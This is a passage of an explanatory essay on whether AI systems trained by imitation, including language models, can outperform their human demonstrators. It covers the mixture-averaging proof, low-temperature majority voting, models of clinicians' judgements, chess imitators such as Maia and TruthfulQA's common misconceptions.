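# Whether AI systems trained on human behaviour can do better than that behaviour

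## Imitation, and what it would mean to do better than the people imitated

Imitation learning is a family of methods that train an AI system on records of what people did, so that it will act similarly in similar situations. Engineers have used it for self-driving cars, helicopter flight and robot control, and most of the training of a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) is a form of it. Some systems trained this way do better than the people they imitate. One chess program learned only from weak players' games and earned a higher rating than any of them. This can seem surprising, because the records include people's mistakes, and one might expect a system that learns to reproduce the records to reproduce the mistakes too, and so do no better than the people who made them. Explaining this requires knowing what exactly the system copies and what counts as doing better.

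### Demonstrations, policies and rewards

Demonstrators are the people or programs whose choices go into the training data. A demonstration is a record of a situation and the action a demonstrator took in it. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The rule can be random. For example, given a camera image, a driving policy might assign a probability of 0.9 to "turn right" and 0.1 to "go straight". Demonstrators have policies too, even if nobody has written them down.

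A reward function scores situations or actions by how good they are. In reinforcement learning, the main alternative to imitation, the system tries out actions, receives rewards and shifts towards whatever earned more. An imitator receives no rewards. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) assumes that a reward function exists, but the learner never observes it and has to come close to the demonstrator's score from the demonstrations alone. The paper also stresses that the demonstrator may follow any policy, good or bad. People use imitation for practical reasons. For example, it is fairly easy to demonstrate a good robotic grasp but hard to write a formula that rewards only good grasps. Demonstrations also come without reasons. In an example from the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), the learner receives the label "turn right" but no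 information about why the expert turned.

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a system to predict the demonstrator's actions. The training program gives the system a recorded situation, compares its predicted probabilities with the action the demonstrator took, and adjusts the system to make that action more probable.

Language models fit this description closely. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and taking the action adds that token to the end of the text. Training a model to predict the next token of human writing is therefore behaviour cloning with the writers as demonstrators. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a special case of the method. According to *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse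 Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this sort of imitation dominates both pretraining, on large bodies of text, and supervised fine-tuning, on example answers. Many models then go through a further stage that rewards the kinds of responses people rate highly, which is no longer pure imitation.

### The argument for a ceiling

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that copying people is enough for competence at many tasks but "has not and likely cannot" produce superhuman intelligence across many important ones. Part of their argument is that the best human data are running out and don't contain theorems nobody has yet proved. A simpler argument reaches a similar conclusion without relying on limits in the data.

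1. Training pushes the system to match the choices of its demonstrators.
2. A system that matches them perfectly reproduces their average: it acts as a demonstrator picked at random would act.
3. An average cannot exceed the best of the things averaged.
4. So the system cannot do better than its best demonstrator.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turn this into a short proof, their Proposition 1. Suppose there are *k* demonstrators, and write fᵢ(y|x) for the probability that demonstrator *i* gives answer *y* in situation *x*. For each situation in the training data, one demonstrator, drawn uniformly at random, supplies the answer. The data then follow the mixture

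f̄(y|x) = (1/k) · [f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)].

The learner minimises cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting probabilities, and this loss is smallest when the learner's probabilities equal those in the data. With unlimited data and no restriction on the functions it can represent, the learner therefore ends up with exactly f̄. Now let R(f) be the average reward that a policy *f* earns over the test situations. Expected reward is a sum of rewards weighted by the probabilities of the answers, so it is linear in those probabilities, and the reward of the mixture is the mean of the separate rewards:

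R(f̄) = (1/k) · [R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)] ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ).

If one demonstrator is right 80% of the time and another 60%, their perfect imitator is right 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when a model trained only to imitate outscores its best demonstrator. The proposition rules this out for any task and any number of demonstrators, as long as its conditions hold.

The proof is valid, so anyone who thinks imitators can do better than their demonstrators has to reject one of its conditions, and there are several they could reject.

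The proposition applies to a system that gives each answer as often as it appears in the data, but engineers can sample answers from the trained system differently. Low-temperature sampling makes a model choose its most probable answers more often than they appear in the data. As the temperature approaches zero, this amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators. If they err in different directions, the most common answer may be right even though each of them is often wrong.

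Then there is the matter of who gets copied. The proposition gives every demonstrator equal weight in every situation. Fixed unequal weights would not help, since a weighted average is still an average. Weights that change with the situation might, because the system could then follow one person on one kind of question and somebody else on another, and Zhang and colleagues grant that transcendence may become possible once the assumption goes. People bring some of this about unprompted. Tom Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, observes that people mostly write about what they know, so that a model which predicts the typical answer to a question about water will sound like a hydrologist. (It will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer.)

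The first premise is false for approaches that do not train the system to match people's choices. The system may instead infer the goal behind those choices and pursue it more effectively, learn from people's judgments of finished work, or learn from outcomes such as won games and checked proofs.

Even plain text can contain information about more than its writers' choices. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the position of Mars night after night but never worked out the laws of its motion. A model trained to predict Brahe's next entry does better the more it captures of how planets move, so training favours knowledge that Brahe lacked. Matching his records would therefore mean predicting Mars's position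 better than he could have. The example shows only that a model could gain such knowledge, and the same supplement reports that language models trained on orbital trajectories have failed to apply Newtonian mechanics.

The proposition also depends on the assumption that the training data cover every situation. Where they do not, the system has to fill the gaps, possibly by combining what different people knew. Cunningham has a small algebraic model of this. In an illustration with house prices, two people both know that a house with a garden and a garage sells for 300. One has also seen it sell for 280 without the garden, and the other has seen it sell for 285 without the garage. If the effects of the garden and the garage on the price add, a system trained on both people's records can work out that the house would sell for 265 without either, which neither person could do alone.

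*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) classifies the ways a model can outperform the people it imitates according to what each requires of the training data. Removing noise requires that different people's errors be uncorrelated. Selecting among specialists requires that they mostly stay within their specialties, and combining their knowledge requires data varied enough to contain many examples of such combination. The taxonomy does not cover the discovery of skills that no demonstrator had.

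Imitating people imperfectly does not in itself make a model better than them, and can easily make it worse. Rohatgi and colleagues note that for any quality score between 0 and 1, the imitator's expected score is at least its source's score minus the Hellinger distance between them, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. But that distance may be large when the model cannot represent its source exactly. Small errors lead to situations the data do not cover, where the model makes further errors, as when a driving policy trained by imitation gradually drifts off the road. In some of their constructed examples, next-token training picks a model whose squared distance from the source grows in proportion to the length of the text, even though the class of models it chooses from contains a good one.

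Proposition 1 also bounds only one way of using one kind of training, so it is not a limit on AI in general. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) found no principled argument that AI will stop improving once it reaches the level of the most capable people, and Proposition 1 does not provide one.

### Four comparisons with people

"Better than people" is ambiguous even when everyone agrees on the right answers. Cunningham distinguishes four comparisons. Each sets the system's mean squared error (the squared gap between answer and truth, averaged over questions) against a different human figure. With *a* for the true answer, âᵢ for the answer of person *i*, *m* people, and E for the average over questions, the human figures are:

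- weak: the average error of the people, (1/m) Σᵢ E[(a − âᵢ)²];
- medium: the error of their average answer, E[(a − (1/m) Σᵢ âᵢ)²];
- strong: the error of the best person, minᵢ E[(a − âᵢ)²];
- super-strong: the error of the best person on each question, E[minᵢ (a − âᵢ)²].

Suppose three people, A, B and C, answer two questions whose true answers are 100 and 50.

| | First question (truth 100) | Second question (truth 50) | Mean squared error |
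|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| B | 110 | 52 | 52 |
| C | 93 | 64 | 122.5 |
| Average answer | 101 | 52 | 2.5 |
| Best answer on each question | 100 | 52 | 2 |

The three people's errors average 74.8. The best person, A, has an error of 50, and the average answer has one-twentieth of that error. The average answer still fails the super-strong comparison, because someone who knew to trust A on the first question and B on the second would have an error of 2.

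This is consistent with the claim that an average cannot exceed the best of the things averaged, because two different averages are involved. The perfect imitator of Proposition 1 gives A's, B's or C's answer with equal chance, so its expected error is the average of their errors, 74.8, which is worse than A's or B's. Averaging the answers themselves lets A's 40 offset C's 64, which lowers the error by 72.3. That difference is exactly the spread of the three people's answers around their average. In general, the average error of the people equals the error of their average answer plus their spread, so the average answer never does worse than people do on average, and it does better whenever they disagree.

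Either the medium or the strong comparison can be the harder one to pass. In the table, a system with a squared error of 30 beats the best person but loses to the average answer. But suppose three people answer 100, 110 and 120 to a question whose correct answer is 100. Their average is 110, which has a squared error of 100, while the best person has no error. The same system would now beat the average answer but lose to the best person, because the people's errors are all in the same direction and averaging doesn't cancel them.

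In Cunningham's view, imitation can easily pass the first three comparisons by reducing noise and combining expertise, but passing the super-strong one also requires filling gaps between what different people know, starting from better assumptions about the world, or using tacit knowledge, which people apply without being able to state it. That seems slightly too strict, because averaging can sometimes be enough. If two people answer 90 and 110 and the truth is 100, their average is exactly right and beats them both. But the super-strong threshold becomes severe as the number of people grows, merely because one of a thousand guesses will be nearly right by luck, and nobody could have said beforehand which one.

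All four comparisons are similar to ones already in use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing AI systems against a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which is close to the weak comparison. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that recent studies define "superforecaster level" as the pooled predictions of expert forecasters, which is a medium comparison. The 1997 match between IBM's Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, was a strong comparison. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose and interpret research experiments, uses the best human attempt on each task. This has the form of the super-strong comparison, but a task may have had as few as two experts, so the threshold is far lower than it would be with a crowd.

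Claims of superhuman performance have often failed to distinguish these. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks on which leading systems had beaten the "human baseline" six times. On one task the baseline was the mean of individual scores, and on others it was a majority vote. People had often answered only 100 of the test questions, while the systems answered all of them. In SQuAD1.1, a reading test, the baseline came from marking one worker's answers against those of the other workers.

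### Better by what standard

Each of the four comparisons needs a true answer, or at least some score, and there is more than one place to get it.

One standard is agreement with people, which is appropriate when the aim is to build something human-like. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) recommends that tests of human-likeness use people's actual responses as the correct answers. Many tests do not do this, and on nine existing benchmarks, human participants agreed with the official labels only 69.7% of the time on average. By this standard, a system can be more typical than any individual, but it cannot surpass people as a group, because their answers define what is correct.

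A system can also achieve the demonstrators' aims better than they do. A chess player who blunders is still trying to win, so a program that avoids the blunder better serves that aim. People's aims are harder to establish outside games. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), distinguishes what people instruct, what they intend, what their behaviour shows they prefer and what they value, and warns that even a clearly expressed intention may be faulty. Behaviour can also mislead, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that clicking on a link may neither benefit a person nor reflect their values.

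Rewarding a system for measured outcomes makes it depend less on human judgement. Silver and Sutton argue for rewards of this kind, such as a resting heart rate for a health assistant or an exam result for a language tutor. They object that human raters judge an action before seeing its consequences, so a system trained on those judgements cannot discover a strategy that the raters fail to appreciate. Measuring outcomes can show that such a strategy works. But somebody still has to choose what to measure, and a tutor could raise exam results without teaching anyone to hold a conversation.

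The last standard is a norm, by which conduct is right or wrong regardless of what people usually do. People who tell convenient lies may believe that lying is wrong, and a system more honest than they are would be better by a norm they accept. But it may not be able to learn this norm from their conduct. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that records of what people chose, however many there are, can't establish what people ought to choose. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes aligning AI with what people want from it when they reflect, namely accuracy over flattery and honesty over validation. By the reasoning of *The Specification Trap*, though, a survey of these aspirations only describes what people want, and somebody still has to judge whether the aspirations should be followed.

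### When people's labels are the answer key

The standard also determines what a test can detect. In many benchmarks, the "ground truth" is a label that a person wrote. If the labeller missed a dog in the background of a photograph, a system that finds the dog loses a point. A perfect score means reproducing the labels, errors included, so a system can't score higher by improving on them. Cunningham concludes that people using such benchmarks would not notice if machines surpassed human performance.

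*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows that the measured benefit of AI help depends on who wrote the answer key. Fifty-one high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect classifier. The classifier had been trained on labels from the same public repository that supplied the X-rays. When the classifier and the repository's label both missed the disease, students who spotted it were marked wrong and students who followed the classifier were marked right. Scored against the repository's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the classifier's help. Scored against a separate panel of radiologists, on the 27 images the panel could classify, it rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain small enough to be chance. The panel's answers can't be treated as the truth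 either, because its three readers agreed poorly before they conferred and may simply grade more severely than the repository's readers did.

A system can still outscore individual people on an answer key that other people wrote, but such results need careful interpretation. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) considers keys made by majority vote. If a fraction *p* of experts gives the majority answer, another expert of the same kind will match it with probability *p*, so *p* is also that expert's expected accuracy. The expert's chance of scoring at least 80 out of 100 is about 1.6 in 100,000 when *p* = 0.6, and 99% when *p* = 0.9. The paper found the same pattern in chest X-rays, using five radiologists' votes as the key and testing three other radiologists against it. These three averaged 95% accuracy where the five had agreed and 63% where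 they had split three to two. On one kind of finding, medical support devices, two leading AI models trailed the radiologists on the unanimous cases by more than 22 points on F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms. On the split cases, the models came out about 4 points ahead. A lead that appears only where experts do little better than chance is poor evidence of superior skill, and at most shows that the models match the majority more closely than a single expert does.

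Looking for places where systems depart from the answer key doesn't help either. *SAM 3* (2025), which presents a model for picking out objects in images, warns that a prediction can disagree with the ground truth without being wrong, but it is difficult to tell when this has happened. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), three AI models judged the significance of points raised in reviews of scientific papers. On a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement, the models agreed with one another at 0.83 to 0.88 and with human experts at only 0.43 to 0.55, while the experts agreed among themselves at 0.44. The models evidently shared a standard of their own. The study had no direct evidence of whether that standard was closer to the truth than the human one, and a flaw common to all three models would have produced the same figures.

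A test can detect an improvement on human labels only if its correct answers come from a source other than those labels. Cunningham suggests taking new photographs of dogs, so that the photographer knows what was in front of the camera, or blurring clear photographs and asking people and machines what the blurred versions contain. These methods work for dogs but not for content moderation, where the right decision about a post is by definition whatever a majority of paid raters or a senior employee decides.

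## Removing random mistakes from human decisions

A random error is a mistake that differs from person to person, or from one occasion to the next when the same person decides again. A shared error is a mistake that most people make in the same direction. Suppose that *m* people estimate some quantity, and that each answer equals the truth plus a shared error *b* plus a random error. The random errors are independent, average zero and have variance σ². One person's expected squared error is then b² + σ², and that of the group's average answer is

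b² + σ²/m.

If people share a bias of b = 5 and their independent random errors have a standard deviation of σ = 20, one person's expected squared error is 425, and the average of 100 people's estimates has an expected squared error of 29. With a million people it would still be about 25, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared bias.

Whether an error counts as random depends on whose decisions are averaged. A doctor who always gives one symptom too much weight repeats the mistake in every case, so averaging that doctor's own decisions preserves it. If the doctor's colleagues have different biases, averaging all of their decisions removes the error. Psychologists were studying the inconsistency of individual experts long before language models existed.

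### Models fitted to clinicians' judgements

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether a formula fitted to a clinician's judgements could be more accurate than the clinician. The data came from 861 psychiatric patients at seven hospitals and clinics. Each had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis (loss of contact with reality) or neurosis (emotional disturbance without that loss), and had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that yields 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used these scores to rate every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

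Goldberg then fitted a linear regression to each psychologist's ratings, which gave the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best predicted those ratings. The fitting did not use the patients' diagnoses, so this was small-scale behaviour cloning, with one demonstrator per model. Goldberg measured the accuracy of both the psychologists and the models by how well their ratings correlated with the diagnoses, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

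The psychologists' accuracy scores averaged 0.28 and their models' averaged 0.31. Twenty-five of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. The margins were small, at most 0.07, but the advantage also appeared on patients not used to fit the models. Models fitted to a tenth of the patients beat the psychologists on the other nine-tenths in 72% of comparisons. The best model scored 0.43, higher than the best psychologist's 0.39. But nobody could have identified that model without the diagnoses, and the typical model scored well below the best psychologist.

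Goldberg's explanation was that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, fatigue and distraction lead the same person to rate the same scores differently on different occasions, whereas a formula always gives the same rating. A further result supports this explanation. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings scored 0.35, and a model fitted to that average scored 0.33. Averaging had already removed much of the inconsistency, so the model had little left to remove.

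### The lens model equation

An equation from the psychology of judgement shows when a model of a judge should win. It belongs to the "lens model" of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which a person perceives the world through cues, such as the 11 scores. The analysis uses two regressions on the same cues, one predicting the truth and the other predicting the judge's answers. The judge's accuracy is then

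rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1−Rₑ²)·√(1−Rₛ²).

- rₐ is the correlation between the judge's answers and the truth.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the truth and the best linear prediction of it from the cues. It is low when the cues say little about the outcome.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's answers and the best linear prediction of them. It is below 1 if the judge wavers, and also if the judge combines cues in some non-linear way.
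- G is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions, and measures how well the judge's weights match the right ones.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge uses valid information that the linear formula misses, such as a telling combination of cues or something that nobody recorded.

The model of the judge applies the judge's weights with perfect consistency, so Rₛ is 1, the second term disappears, and the model scores G·Rₑ. If G = 0.9, Rₑ = Rₛ = 0.7 and C = 0, the judge scores 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.44 and the model scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If C is 0.4 instead, the second term adds 0.4 × 0.51 = 0.204 to the judge's score, bringing it to 0.645, higher than the model's. With these values of G, Rₑ and Rₛ, the judge outscores the model once C exceeds about 0.37.

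The model keeps the judge's G, so if the judge systematically gives cues the wrong weights, the model will too. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser, who warned in 1965 that if judges have common misconceptions about a piece of information, a simulation of them will also misuse it.

Putting Goldberg's averages into the equation shows why the gains were so small. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. Perfect consistency raises the first term from 0.24 to 0.31, a gain of 0.07, but losing the second term removes nearly 0.05. The model ends up only slightly ahead because the psychologists knew a little that a weighted sum could not express.

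Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected the same quantities from 259 task settings in 78 papers. On average, people scored 0.55, and the models of them would have scored 0.64. People's consistency averaged 0.80. The models' advantage was larger when people had little expertise and no chance to learn the task, and smaller when they had to find or infer the cues themselves instead of receiving them as numbers.

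### Random weights do about as well

In 1971 the psychologist Robyn Dawes gave much the same explanation as Goldberg, that experts follow valid principles poorly and the model extracts those principles. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) withdrew this explanation ("I was wrong") after a simple test. If the experts' weights contained special knowledge, models using them should predict better than models using arbitrary weights. For each of five data sets, Dawes had an assistant construct 10,000 linear models with random weights. Only the signs were fixed in advance, so that a higher aptitude score, for example, always counted in a student's favour. The figures below are average correlations with the true values.

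| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

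The judges' own weights were clearly better than random ones only for the ellipses, where people had learned the correct value after every guess. Equal weights beat the models of the judges on all five tasks. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding up relevant evidence in the right direction, the same way every time. The exact weights matter little. For example, if *x* and *y* are uncorrelated and equally variable, x + 2y and 2x + y still correlate at 0.80.

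This weakens the idea that a model extracts an expert's hidden knowledge. The experts still contributed something important. Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that people are good at choosing which cues to consider and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, but bad at combining them. But a good part of the gain came from the researchers' decision to allow only weighted sums. A large neural network without that restriction can represent a judge's erratic combinations of cues as easily as the sensible ones, so it may need some other way of discarding noise.

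### Where the models lost

Researchers have since fitted models to the decisions of many other experts, including bail judges, and the models are not always more accurate than the people they imitate. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks and 1,110 models of individual decision-makers. ("Bootstrapping" here means replacing decision-makers with models of themselves.) It excluded studies in which the decision-makers received feedback. The models' correlation with the truth was higher than the decision-makers' by 0.07 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13. The gain was 0.03 for experts, with an interval that included zero, and 0.12 for novices. A second analysis, which corrected for measurement error in a subset of the tasks, found larger gains overall and slightly larger gains for experts than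 for novices, so it is unclear which group benefits more.

Kaufmann and Wittmann count 10 tasks in which the models were not superior, but their list of results, rounded to two decimal places, shows people ahead in 11 and tied with the models in six. People had the largest advantage in one study, where clinicians and students estimating IQ from summaries of the Rorschach inkblot test beat their models by 0.14 to 0.19. People also did better than models at predicting which life insurance salesmen would succeed, forecasting sales and detecting lies from polygraph charts. People and models tied on four forecasts of temperature and rainfall. By the lens model equation, a judge can beat a model that has any validity only if C is positive, so the judges who beat their models must have used something that the weighted sum left out.

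Whether a model outperforms the person it copies can depend heavily on how it represents its cues. According to Dawes, Robert Libby gave 43 loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked them to predict which would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their models 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own model. Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, so he rescaled them and fitted the models again, after which 72% of the models beat their officers. The officers' decisions had not changed, but the new models could capture more of how the officers made them.

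Modelling a judge can also fail when the judgments don't predict the outcome. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, which Dawes also describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the features did predict survival when Einhorn fitted a formula to the survival times. The doctors had recorded the right features but combined them badly, and correcting this required data on outcomes as greater consistency would not have helped. Kaufmann and Wittmann list the models of these doctors as no better than the doctors.

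### Taking the most common choice

A regression predicts roughly what a judge would say on average. Choices between separate options, such as a knight move and a bishop move, can't be averaged. A model can instead take the option that demonstrators choose most often, and low-temperature sampling approaches this. Sampling at temperature τ usually means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1, so τ = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

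Zhang and colleagues, whose Proposition 1 showed that a perfect imitator cannot outscore its best demonstrator, prove two further results about such sampling. (They use a slightly different formula for temperature, with the same limit at zero.) In Proposition 2, they show that a policy that always gives the most probable answer outscores the best demonstrator if and only if sampling also does so at every temperature up to some threshold below 1. This is because the expected reward from sampling approaches that of the most probable answer as the temperature falls. The outcome therefore depends on whether, across the test situations, the most common choice earns more than the best person does, which the proposition does not establish.

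Proposition 3 proves that, at a low enough temperature, an imitator outscores a single demonstrator who chooses completely at random with probability ρ and otherwise chooses a best option. This holds for any ρ strictly between 0 and 1. If ρ = 0.9 and a position has 20 options, only one of them best, the demonstrator chooses each wrong option with probability 0.9/20 = 0.045 and the best one with probability 0.045 + 0.1 = 0.145. The demonstrator is wrong more than 85% of the time, but the best option is still the most common choice, so a system that always picks the most common choice is never wrong. The example needs only one person, which makes it the counterpart of Goldberg's models. Its assumptions are very generous, since it requires unlimited data and mistakes that favour no wrong option over any other.

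### The chess experiment

To test these ideas on real mistakes, Zhang and colleagues trained language models with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess website. They started with about a billion games from 2023 and removed every game with a player rated above a cap, which was 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. (A higher rating means a stronger player.) The training data contained only the written moves and the result of each game, with no ratings, rules or pictures of the board. The models learned to predict the next character of the record.

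Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, 100 at each of three strengths. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always plays its most probable move, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. Elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the model capped at 1000, but either figure is far above the rating of any player in that model's training data. At a temperature of 1, neither model exceeded its cap, as Proposition 1 predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

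The researchers also checked where the improvement came from. In 100 games that the weakest-trained model had played at a temperature of 0.001, they compared the move it played at each turn with 100 moves sampled at a temperature of 1. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each move. The low temperature raised this chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, from 37.8% to just under 40%, and raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The gain was uneven, with large improvements in a few positions. One would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonable moves but occasionally blunder, and different players blunder in different places.

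Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. As evidence, they measured how varied people's moves were in common positions and found that the variety fell as the cap rose. Their measure was normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone plays the same move and 1 when all legal moves are equally popular.

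The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from only three models, and most positions in the middle of a game occur just once, so the measurement covers mainly openings and endgames. Entropy also does not distinguish between disagreement about good moves and disagreement about bad ones. Another possibility is that a small network that is never given the board position plays at about 1500 at best, whoever it learns from. That would explain why the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 performed so similarly.

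*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a network with 355 million parameters that learned from 91 million human games and takes the desired rating as an input. Allie was set to imitate players rated about 2500 and played against people of that strength. It performed at a rating of 2136 when it sampled moves in proportion to their probability, and at 2260 when it always played the most probable move. Removing the noise helped, but Allie was still about 240 points weaker than the players it was imitating. It reached 2528 only when it also searched through possible continuations. Strong players calculate ahead, and a network that does not will copy them imperfectly. So as the people being imitated get stronger, an imitator probably gains less from removing their mistakes and loses more through its own.

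### Does Maia play above its level?

Maia is a family of chess programs designed to play like people of a given strength, mistakes included. In 2020 its developers at the research group CSSLab trained nine networks, each on 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999 (CSSLab, 2020). Each network predicts the move that a person in its band would make, and does not search ahead when it plays.

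Maia's developers say that every version plays above the rating band it was trained on. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing the 1100 version to facing a committee of 1100-rated players, who "tend to average out their idiosyncratic mistakes". Published ratings for that version support this. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives it a rating of 1487 at blitz, a fast form of the game, and an undated page on Lichess shows 1459 at blitz and 1578 at slower games. In the Allie study, Maia performed at 1251 against players rated 1100, a smaller gain.

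The claim is doubtful for the strongest version. Another undated Lichess page rates the network trained on 1900-level games at 1751 to 1761, well below its band. In the Allie study, however, Maia performed at 2138 against players rated 2500. The study always used the Maia network closest to the opponent's rating, which in those games means the 1900 version. Neither figure settles the question, because the Lichess rating is for rapid games and the Allie result is for blitz, which is rated separately. *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, a blog post by a chess player, tested the 1100, 1500 and 1900 versions on 20,552 chess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved if the first move was right. The versions were almost equally good, with performance ratings of 1411, 1434 and 1435, although the players whose games they were trained on were up to 800 points apart.

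Random error accounts for part of this pattern. *Chessformer*, a 2026 paper on the third generation of Maia, found that accuracy in predicting weak players' moves levels off at about 50% because their play is so inconsistent, while strong play is more predictable. This supports the view that models that imitate weak players have more noise to remove.

But weak players' mistakes are partly predictable. Even when someone makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. CSSLab points out that this would be impossible if weak play were good play with random blunders mixed in. The 1100 version is also much better at predicting 1100-rated players than 1900-rated ones, so weaker players share characteristic mistakes. When such a mistake is the most popular move in a position, Maia will play it too.

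### When most people make the same mistake

Suppose that 40% of people choose the right move in some position, and 15% choose each of four wrong moves. Most people are wrong, but the right move is still the most common, so a system that always picks the most common move is always right. If instead 45% choose the same tempting mistake, 40% choose the right move and 15% choose some other move, the system is always wrong, because the mistake is now the most common move.

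| | Right move, τ = 1 | Right move, τ = 0.1 | Right move, τ → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong choices spread over four moves | 40% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| One mistake chosen by 45% | 40% | 24% | 0% |

People were equally accurate in both cases, but in the second, lowering the temperature turns a system that is right two times in five into one that is never right. More data wouldn't fix this, because the mistake is the most common choice. People can also choose entirely independently and still be tempted by the same wrong move. So the condition in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that errors be uncorrelated has to mean in practice that no single wrong answer is more common than the right one.

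Written text contains many errors of this kind, because people repeat popular falsehoods. For *TruthfulQA* (2021), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The language models they tested chose the most probable token at each step, so random sampling cannot explain the models' mistakes. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse, although they usually predict text better. The researchers had discarded most of the draft questions that GPT-3, a leading model, answered correctly, which made the test harder for similar models. But when they changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the misconceptions appear to be why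 larger models did worse on the original questions.

The test has since become less useful. Its questions and answers have been public for five years, and Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed in 2025 that simple rules could get about 80% on its original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a more informative result, because it tested the same model before and after further training. After learning only to predict text, GPT-4 was just slightly more truthful than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. It improved greatly after OpenAI trained it on people's judgements of its answers.

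## Learning from demonstrators of different quality

Most records of human behaviour come from people of differing skill, and the records usually don't show who was good at what. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* distinguishes three ways a system trained on such data can do better than the people in it. In "skill denoising", pooling the data removes mistakes that vary from person to person, but this fails where most people make the same mistake. A system can still do well there through "skill selection", which means following the few who know better. In "skill generalization", it combines what different people knew, and can sometimes answer questions that none of them could.

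### Following the right person on each question

The proof that an imitator cannot beat its best demonstrator assumed that everyone supplies an equal share of the answers in every situation. Suppose instead that two people, A and B, write different amounts about different things. Let g(a|x) be the share of the data on question *x* that comes from A, and rₐ(x) the score A can expect on it, with g(b|x) and r_b(x) defined likewise for B. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* proves that a model reproducing the data exactly can outscore both people only if

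E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0,

where E is the average over the test questions. On the whole, the person who is more accurate on a question has to be the one who writes more about it.

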